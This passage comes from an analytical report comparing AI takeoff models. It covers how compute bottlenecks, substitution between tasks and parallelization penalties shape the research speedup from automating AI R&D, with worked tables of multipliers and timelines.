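He puts the most weight on the variety of ways to improve AI. A laboratory might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, or build better software around an existing model, and only one of these has to work for it to avoid a compute shortage. By contrast, in a CES function with negative ρ, the scarcest input limits progress. Sceptics answer that ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments, and that progress on a fixed stock of chips will slow once a laboratory has made its experiments as efficient as it can.

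Davidson also considers a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, after asking AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour. AI researchers can run the same experiment at a smaller scale, while a washing machine factory has no comparable option. Choosing ρ to give a plausible limit is reasonable, but it infers the parameter from a judgement about the answer. Davidson's view is therefore weak support for the AI Futures Model's limit of 20, which comes from the same kind of judgement.

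The manufacturing data also typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies find production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They would still have to find out which new methods work, which may take experiments.

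When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability with the same chips. Better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments it can run close in size to the largest training runs, and a sceptic can argue that only these are informative. But Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, and algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against an extreme bottleneck, though a growing research workforce may have hidden a milder one.

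Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. If his range for ρ is right, the Full Takeoff Model's best guess of −0.5 is too pessimistic for experiments.

In support of large speedups, Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. But a severe slowdown would not imply a large speedup from adding researchers, because a stronger bottleneck makes the loss larger and the gain smaller. In Davidson's formula, losing 90% of the labour cuts progress to 28% of its old pace at ρ = −0.2 and to 18% at ρ = −1, where the bottleneck is stronger.

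### Whether small experiments are informative

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports research from a University of Chicago group, which found that the past algorithmic advances that most improved capabilities at scale also needed the most compute to find and validate. This would be evidence that experiment compute is a strong bottleneck.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* disagreed about the three largest advances, which were the transformer, mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each input) and multi-query attention (which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text). The commenter estimated that researchers originally found all three with about 10^19 operations, roughly a ten-millionth of what a frontier training run uses. Both observations can be true, because an idea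 may work in a small experiment and become more valuable at scale, while researchers still need larger experiments to distinguish it from the many small successes that stop helping at larger scales.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that algorithms for initial training improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have looked for algorithms suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have reason to look for different algorithms.

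The AI 2027 supplement estimates that a superhuman coder gains a factor of 1.2 to 2 from running smaller experiments. The commenter's examples make that modest factor look plausible. Josephson's finding is more of a problem for the later milestones, whose multipliers require decades' worth of progress from very little experiment compute.

### Two estimates from the same company data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure substitution at AI companies directly, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of staff and research compute changed with prices. If a company minimises its costs, the CES function implies

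ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant,

where K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage, p is the price of a unit of computation, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, equal to 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. The company will then use 10^σ times as much compute per employee. If σ is above 1, compute takes a growing share of spending and unlimited labour has no ceiling on what it can achieve. If σ is below 1, compute's share falls and there is a ceiling.

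Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 (or 0.66 when they allowed for errors in the data). This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so labour could replace compute easily.

They then replaced compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company can also run more frontier-sized experiments.

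The results differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a single frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages because training runs grew so quickly. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computation. When the price is measured per unit of computation, this is what one would expect if computation replaces labour well. When it is measured per frontier-sized experiment, the share of spending rose along with the price, as one would expect if labour could not easily replace experiments.

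In the compute version, an informative experiment needs the same amount of compute however large the best model is. In the frontier version, the compute needed rises in proportion to the largest training run. Neither assumption is obviously wrong, and the true relationship could easily be in between.

The data are too weak to show which version of the estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no measurements of research compute for most companies and years, so they set it at a third of training compute throughout, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data, although they want to estimate its effect. They acknowledge that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The frontier version fits very closely (an R² of 0.98), but this is not reassuring, because once the regression accounts for training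 compute, prices have only differences in headcount left to explain.

The one-third ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The ratio of experiment to training compute would then be nine to one instead of one to three, although the definitions may differ. A constant error in this ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

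The compute version is sensitive to other choices too. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowers σ from 2.58 to 1.49, and a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. It corresponds to ρ = −0.12, well within Davidson's range, and gives a ceiling of about 325 with equal weights. Its standard error is 0.10, so it is also compatible with no ceiling. The frontier estimates stay close to zero or below it in every check.

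The takeoff models all assume values of σ between the two main estimates. Kwa's Cobb-Douglas rule has a σ of 1, the AI Futures Model's median is 0.87, and the Full Takeoff Model's ρ of −0.5 corresponds to 0.67. All of them underestimate what unlimited labour can do if the compute version is right, and greatly overestimate it if the frontier version is right. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham's 2026 paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

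### Compute's share of the research budget

The weight α is easier to estimate than ρ, and it changes the ceiling nearly as much. When a company divides its budget well, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending at leading laboratories, and use two-thirds.

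If the weight on compute is two-thirds instead of a half, Davidson's ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6, which is below what he considers plausible. Keeping the ceiling at 30 would require a ρ of about −0.12. The two-thirds estimate supports the AI Futures Model, which has a compute weight of 0.63 at its median parameters. It is also consistent with Kwa's low exponent on labour, because multiplying a labour share of one-third by a λ of 0.6 gives 0.2, and Kwa's central value is 0.21. Redwood Research's labour exponent of 0.55 looks high by comparison.

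The compute share also affects whether software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold of 1. But if labour supplies only a third of research effort and ρ is zero, the returns are a third as large, or 0.4 to 0.6. Progress would then slow down, even though the speedup from adding labour has no hard ceiling. Davidson considers the returns comfortably high enough for acceleration when ρ is zero, so agreement on the value of ρ would not resolve this dispute.

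Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid these parameters by asking how much research effort rises with AI capability. In their calibration, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, raises research productivity by at least 15%. The fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic's survey, spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, works out to about 9% per point. They consider the survey figure too high and note that labour is only part of research. If labour's share is one-third, a fourfold labour gain raises research effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3% per point.

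This reasoning assumes that companies chose their budgets well, and the budget shares may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. The increase suggests that OpenAI found AI labour more valuable than some other uses of the same chips, which is evidence against a severe shortage of experiment compute. But the increase cannot be used to estimate ρ without the actual share.

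### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both labour and compute, using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list no such experiment among the existing evidence.

They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers could help to estimate λ and the weight on compute, but would be almost no help in estimating ρ. With equal weights and no parallelization penalty, doubling labour raises progress by 37% if ρ is −0.5 and by 41% if ρ is zero, a difference too small for any manager to judge.

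Larger changes in the ratio of labour to compute would be much more informative. A laboratory cannot hire 100 times as many researchers, but it can change the ratio by the same factor by giving one team a hundredth of its usual compute. The team would keep about 3% of its normal pace if ρ is −0.5 and 10% if ρ is zero. For a tenfold cut, the figures are 23% and 32%. Respondents to the informal polls behind the AI 2027 supplement gave answers from 20% to 100% for a cut of that size, a range far too wide to tell the two values of ρ apart.

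### What economists know about parallel research

Most evidence on λ comes from studies of how patents or productivity grow with research input. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many such studies and found an average exponent of about 0.2 and some evidence of publication bias. At 0.2, ten times the resources yield only 1.6 times as much new knowledge per year. Individual estimates vary widely. The table of earlier work in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) includes values of 0.12 to 0.3 from American patent data and 0.2 to 0.85 from comparisons of OECD countries.

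Estimates tend to be higher when researchers measure input by labour. One likely reason is rising wages, which GATE also allows for. The average of 0.2 is therefore better evidence for GATE's exponent of 0.14 on spending than for any model's penalty on labour. It is still a reason to doubt values as high as Davidson's 0.7.

λ is hard to estimate from historical data because research input and technology usually grow together. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used American productivity and researcher numbers from 1948 to 2014. The two series had a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data held about as much information as three independent observations. The paper's best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, which is consistent with extra researchers having no effect.

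The Stockfish chess data that GATE relies on gave a much more precise estimate of λ, 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. The input in that estimate is the number of tests developers ran each day, not the number of developers, so it describes diminishing returns to experiments. It suggests that the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.65 for experiment compute is too high, but it is less directly relevant to the penalties that models apply for adding researchers. Developers may also have run more tests when they had promising ideas, in which case the estimate mixes cause and effect.

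For computer vision, which is closer to modern AI research, Erdil and colleagues had only a single figure for average software progress. They estimated λ at 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.0, and their result for reinforcement learning was almost the same. Both intervals include the penalties in all the takeoff models, as well as values above 1, which would mean that doubling the workforce more than doubles progress.

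### Whether the penalty applies to AI copies

Some of the losses in human research would not affect AI. As a field grows, it may have to recruit less able researchers, whereas every copy of an AI system is as good as the original. Copies can also read each other's results immediately, which should prevent some duplicated work. Both differences are reasons to expect a λ closer to 1 than estimates based on human data.

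Copies of one system tend to have the same ideas. *Does AI speed up research?* reports that, as of March 2026, an AI agent could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running it twice did not yield two weeks' worth. The article compares the agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, leaving nothing for a second identical robot to pick. For this kind of work, λ is close to zero after the first run, and further progress has to come from people or a more capable AI.

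This evidence supports the AI 2027 supplement's discount for a less diverse workforce and the AI Futures Model's separate treatment of research taste. It is a problem for the Full Takeoff Model, in which more AI workers of the same ability always add some progress. But the evidence comes from repeated runs of an agent on optimisation problems, and a team of agents that shared results and deliberately tried different approaches might do considerably better.

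Making researchers faster differs from adding more of them, because a researcher who works faster does not duplicate anyone's work. For the superhuman coder's 30-fold increases in speed and numbers, a λ of 0.4 gives a 15-fold gain if it applies to both and a 117-fold gain if it applies only to numbers. Economists' estimates of λ concern the amount of research input, not how fast each person thinks, so they do not justify applying λ to speed. But very fast researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments, so a modeller who applies λ only to numbers has to be more careful about the limit on compute.

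With any λ above zero, the exponent also implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, as Ho and Whitfill point out. Real research includes steps that have to happen in order, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell that combines research input and current software quality in a CES function with negative ρ. Adding researchers then speeds up progress only until software quality becomes the constraint. This is more realistic for a workforce that grows a millionfold, but Ho and Whitfill say it is also harder to estimate.

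## One automation path put through each conversion rule: when the speedup looks sudden

The published multipliers from takeoff models are hard to compare because the models differ in both their inputs and their conversion rules. A larger speedup may come from a different rule, or only from a higher guess about the number of AI workers. Putting the same automated shares and the same AI output through each rule isolates the effect of the rule.

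### The same shares and the same AI output

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and AI produces 30 times the original human output on every task it has taken over. At 50% automation, AI then does as much work as 1,500 of the original researchers would, and at 100% as much as 3,000. People move to the tasks that AI cannot do, where output per task rises to 1/(1 − f) times its old level. The CES function gives a research input multiplier of

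M = [f·30^ρ + (1 − f)^(1 − ρ)]^(1/ρ).

With Davidson's ρ of −0.5 and half the tasks automated, the first term in the brackets is 0.091 and the second is 0.354. They add up to 0.445, and 0.445^−2 is 5.1.

The formula needs a correction near full automation. At 99%, all 100 people would work on the last 1% of tasks and produce 100 times the old output there, while AI produced only 30 times the old output on every other task. The laboratory would do better to move some of them back to work alongside AI, which the equations in *GATE* also allow. With about 31 people on the last tasks and the other 69 spread across the rest, output on every task is 30.7 times its old level. People start to move back at 96.7% automation, and from there M = 30f + 1.

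The table starts with this reference case. The next five rows each change one assumption in it, and the last two rows change two.

| Rule | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case (ρ = −0.5, people move) | 1.8 | 5.1 | 18 | 26 | 31 | 31 |
| Unlimited AI output | 2.0 | 8 | 125 | 1,000 | 1 million | unlimited |
| Parallelization penalty of λ = 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 11 | 11 |
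| Experiments on fixed chips are 30% of tasks | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Tasks replace each other less well (ρ = −2) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 11 | 22 | 31 | 31 |
| People do not move | 1.4 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 14 | 27 | 30 |
| People do not move, ρ = −2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 30 |
| Amdahl's law | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 23 | 30 |

(In the row with experiments, the shares refer to the other 70% of tasks. In the rows where people do not move, anyone whose task AI takes over stops contributing.)

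### What each assumption changes

Limiting AI output has the largest effect near full automation. At 90% automation, it lowers the multiplier from 1,000 to 26, and it removes the final spike. In the reference case, the last ten percentage points of automation raise the multiplier only from 26 to 31. Most of the growth comes earlier, between 20% and 80% automation, while people are still the bottleneck.

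The position of the flat part depends on the arbitrary choice of 30. If AI instead produced 1,000 times the old output on each task, the multiplier would be 277 at 90% automation and 1,001 at 100%, so the last ten points would more than triple it. A late spike therefore requires AI that can do far more work on each task than people did.

A parallelization penalty of 0.7 lowers a multiplier of 26 to about 10 (the penalty's row shows the initial progress multiplier). The penalty reduces large multipliers more than small ones, which flattens the curve. It is too harsh if AI reaches its 30-fold output through speed instead of extra copies.

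Running experiments on a fixed stock of chips lowers the multiplier even more. With full automation, it falls from 31 to 5.5, and unlimited AI labour would raise it only to 11. Applying the parallelization penalty as well leaves a multiplier of 2.0 at 50% automation and 3.3 at 100%. Automating the second half of its research would then speed up a laboratory by a smaller factor than automating the first half, with no explosive speedup along the way. The 30% share is borrowed from hardware research, so the exact numbers are only illustrative.

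Keeping people where they are delays the rise but barely changes where it ends. The multiplier at 90% automation is 14 instead of 26, but at 100% it is 30 instead of 31, because by then AI does nearly all the work. This fits a remark in *GATE* that the movement of workers typically has a modest effect on the overall path of economic growth. The effect is large, however, in a forecast of the years before full automation.

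Lowering ρ moves the reference curve towards Amdahl's law. If tasks could not replace each other at all, the multiplier would follow Amdahl's formula for an AI that takes no time, 1/(1 − f), until AI's own output became the limit. If people do not move between tasks, the curve drops below the Amdahl row once ρ is below −1. At ρ = −2, automating 90% of research only triples output, and automating the remaining 10% then multiplies output by almost ten.

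The value of ρ therefore matters much more if researchers cannot change tasks. *GATE* lets users choose any value from −5 to −0.2. At 90% automation, that range gives multipliers from 16 to 27 if researchers can change tasks and from 1.6 to 19 if they cannot. Economists have argued at length about ρ, but a forecaster who is sure that researchers can change tasks has much less need to settle its value.

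The choice of conversion rule also affects estimates from real data. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) converted an eightfold rise in code output into a speedup for research as a whole. It used the Cobb-Douglas rule (ρ = 0) and assumed, pessimistically, that AI had helped only with code. If researchers spend half their time coding, their speedup is the square root of 8, or 2.8. With the same data, a ρ of −0.5 gives 2.2 and Amdahl's law gives 1.8. If the time saved on coding also doubled the output of all other work, a ρ of −0.5 would give 3.6.

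### Two meanings of "sudden"

A speedup can be sudden in the share, when a few more percentage points of automation raise the multiplier a great deal, or in time, when the multiplier rises a great deal within a few months. For each rule, the table gives the automated share at which the multiplier passes 2, 5 and 10, and the months between those points on a fast and a slow automation path.

| Rule | Passes 2 | Passes 5 | Passes 10 | Fast path: months from 2 to 5, then 5 to 10 | Slow path: months from 2 to 5, then 5 to 10 |
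|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 24% | 50% | 66% | 8, then 5 | 23, then 14 |
| Unlimited AI output | 21% | 42% | 54% | 7, then 3 | 20, then 10 |
| Parallelization penalty | 33% | 66% | 91% | 10, then 12 | 27, then 32 |
| Experiments on fixed chips | 36% | 86% | never | 17, then never | 47, then never |
| ρ = −2 | 37% | 66% | 79% | 8, then 5 | 23, then 13 |
| People do not move | 36% | 68% | 84% | 9, then 6 | 26, then 18 |
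| People do not move, ρ = −2 | 75% | 96% | 99% | 15, then 11 | 41, then 30 |
| Amdahl's law | 52% | 83% | 93% | 11, then 7 | 29, then 20 |

The fast and slow paths both use the S-shaped automation curve and parameter ranges in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, which means 7 months of growth on the fast path and 20 months on the slow one. Going from 20% to 99% takes 3.5 years on the fast path and almost 10 on the slow one.

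These paths hold the growth of effective compute constant, so faster research does not speed up automation in turn. This is unrealistic, but it isolates the effect of the conversion rule.

By the first measure, the rule with ρ = −2 and people who do not move is the most sudden in the table. Its multiplier doubles from 5 to 10 as the automated share rises from 96% to 99%. Those three percentage points take 11 months on the fast path and two and a half years on the slow one. The reference case needs 17 points for the same doubling but crosses them in 5 months on the fast path and 14 on the slow one, so its speedup is more sudden in calendar time.

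METR's own rule, with its central labour exponent of 0.21, is a more extreme example. The multiplier passes 5 at 99.95% automation and 10 at 99.998%, a difference of about 0.05 percentage points in automation. At the growth rates above, that increase in automation would take two to five years.

The reason is the long tail of the S-curve. METR chose this shape partly because it is simple and partly because of an intuition that once AI does more than half of research, each further unit of progress should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. Going from 90% to 99% then takes about as long as going from 99% to 99.9%. Under a rule with strong bottlenecks, most of the speedup comes in these slow last few percentage points.

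The ranking reverses on a path without a tail, such as the straight-line interpolation in Davidson's model and GATE. If automation rose steadily from 20% to 100% over 4.3 years, the time this takes for research tasks in Davidson's median run, the multiplier would rise from 5 to 10 in two months under the rule with ρ = −2 and no movement, and in eleven months in the reference case.

Whether the speedup looks sudden can depend on a seemingly minor detail of the curve, its ceiling. Adding the AI Futures Model's 105% ceiling to the fast path shortens the doubling from 11 months to 3 under the rule with ρ = −2 and no movement, but hardly affects the reference case. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a ceiling of 100% from one of 105%, so a forecast of a sudden jump just before full automation deserves little confidence if it depends on the ceiling.

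The pace of automation matters as much as its shape. In Davidson's 10,000 runs, the fastest tenth went from 20% to 100% of research tasks in 1.6 years or less, and the slowest tenth took 14.6 years or more. If automation rises in a straight line, the reference case's speedup doubles from 5 to 10 in four months on a 1.6-year path and in three years on a 14.6-year path, under the same conversion rule. In Epoch's GATE model, users set how much more effective compute full automation needs than the first new automation. *GATE* warns that too small a gap can make automation "overly 'jumpy'".

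### Feedback and delays

In a full takeoff model, a higher multiplier also speeds up the automation path. A simple calculation gives an upper limit on this effect. It uses the row with the parallelization penalty, treats fivefold yearly growth in software efficiency as the pace without AI, and multiplies that growth rate by the progress multiplier at each moment. The time the multiplier takes to rise from 5 to 10 then falls from 12 months to about 2 on the fast path, and from 32 months to about 6 on the slow one.

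The true reduction would be smaller, because this calculation ignores that ideas get harder to find. But it shows how a curve with no steep section can still produce a sudden takeoff. The parallelization penalty gives one of the flattest curves in the table, and the feedback compensates by shortening the time between one automation share and the next.

Delays in adopting AI can also make a takeoff look more sudden. Davidson expects weaker AI to take longer to deploy than stronger AI, which may need little help from the organisations that use it. Suppose a laboratory takes a year to reorganise around AI that can do half its research, but only a month to adopt AI that can do 90%. On the fast path, these two levels of ability arrive about 15 months apart, but the laboratory would see their effects only about four months apart.

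Anyone tracking the speedup from outside has to work in the opposite direction, inferring the automated share from a measured multiplier. METR suggests asking laboratory employees about their current uplift and converting the answer to an automated share f with the formula uplift = 1/(1 − f). An uplift of 2 would then mean that AI does 50% of research. The same answer means 24% in the reference case, and 75% with ρ = −2 and no movement. METR's estimate that AI did between 25% and 50% of research in January 2026 also rests on this conversion. That range corresponds to an uplift of 1.3 to 2 under METR's rule, but 2.1 to 5.1 in the reference case.

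### Why the other models do not fit on the same chart

The Full Takeoff Model takes the automated share of research as an input, so the table applies to it directly. The AI 2027 supplement has only milestones, so plotting it requires guessing what share of research each one covers.

In their reply to the Amdahl's law objection, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time. If a superhuman coder does exactly that half, the supplement's multiplier is 5 at 50% automation and 25 at 100%. The closeness of these values to the reference case's 5.1 and 31 means little, because the supplement's figures already allow for scarce experiment compute, and its coder has 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, not just 30 times the output. If implementation made up 80% of research instead, the supplement's 5 would be compared with the reference case's 18.

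The chart cannot show the supplement's higher multipliers, 250 and 2,000, under any guess. AI already does all the research at the superhuman researcher milestone, so the share stays at 100% while the multiplier rises another 80-fold. That rise comes from better judgement, which the automated share does not measure.

The supplement can still be compared on calendar time. With its median of 4 human years for the first gap, the exponential curve takes the multiplier from 5 to 10 in three months. That is faster than the reference case on either path and about as fast as unlimited AI output on the fast path.

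GATE's automated share covers the whole economy, so comparing it with the table's results requires assuming that AI automates the economy along the same path, that the stock of machines and buildings stays fixed, and that research keeps its share of world output. Under these assumptions, and with the reference case's gain in labour, GATE's exponents imply that software improves 1.16 times as fast at 50% automation and 1.37 times as fast at 100%.

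Automation alone therefore never takes GATE past even the lowest threshold. To double the pace of software progress at full automation, the planner would also have to raise the research share of output about fifteenfold. The planner could do this at any time, so a sudden acceleration in GATE doesn't have to coincide with any particular level of automation.

The AI Futures Model falls between these cases because its share covers only coding. If output on each automated coding task is 30-fold and the other parameters keep the model's own values, coding automation multiplies progress by 1.2 at 50%, 1.7 at 90% and 1.8 at 100%. For a multiplier above 2, the company also needs an AI with about the median researcher's research taste. For a multiplier above 5, the company's average research taste must be 2.8 times that of its human staff, which requires an AI with taste nearly as good as that of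 the best researcher in a thousand. A multiplier above 10 requires average taste 5.6 times that of the human staff, which is beyond the human range.

A sudden speedup in the AI Futures Model therefore depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves, and very little on the last few coding tasks. AI Futures Project also reports that the model gives lower probabilities to both very fast and very slow takeoffs than AI 2027 did. This is because the new simulation keeps adding chips, which is separate from the conversion rule.

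### The four models side by side

The last two rows of the table apply the common test to the models where it can be used. The results are software progress multipliers before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI 2027 supplement | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the share covers | Research tasks | All tasks in the economy | No share, only milestones | Coding tasks |
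| AI output per automated task | Limited by chips | Limited by chips, lower on harder tasks | 30 times the speed and 30 times the agents | Limited by chips, rises with effective compute |
| People whose tasks AI takes over | Move to other research tasks | Move by default, or stay | No explicit rule | Move to other coding tasks |
| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.5 | −0.65 | None | −2 |
| Exponent on extra research input | 0.7 | 0.14, on spending | Judged case by case | 0.5, on coding labour |
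| Experiment compute | Fixed share of research tasks | Left out | Judged case by case | Limits coding gains to about 20-fold |
| Choice of experiments | Not separate | Not separate | Drives the multipliers above 25 | Separate multiplier for research taste |
| Multiplier at 50% automation | 3.1, or 2.0 with experiments | 1.2 | 5, if coding is half of research | 1.2, before research taste |
| Multiplier at 100% automation | 11, or 3.3 with experiments | 1.4 | 25, rising to 2,000 | 1.8, before research taste |
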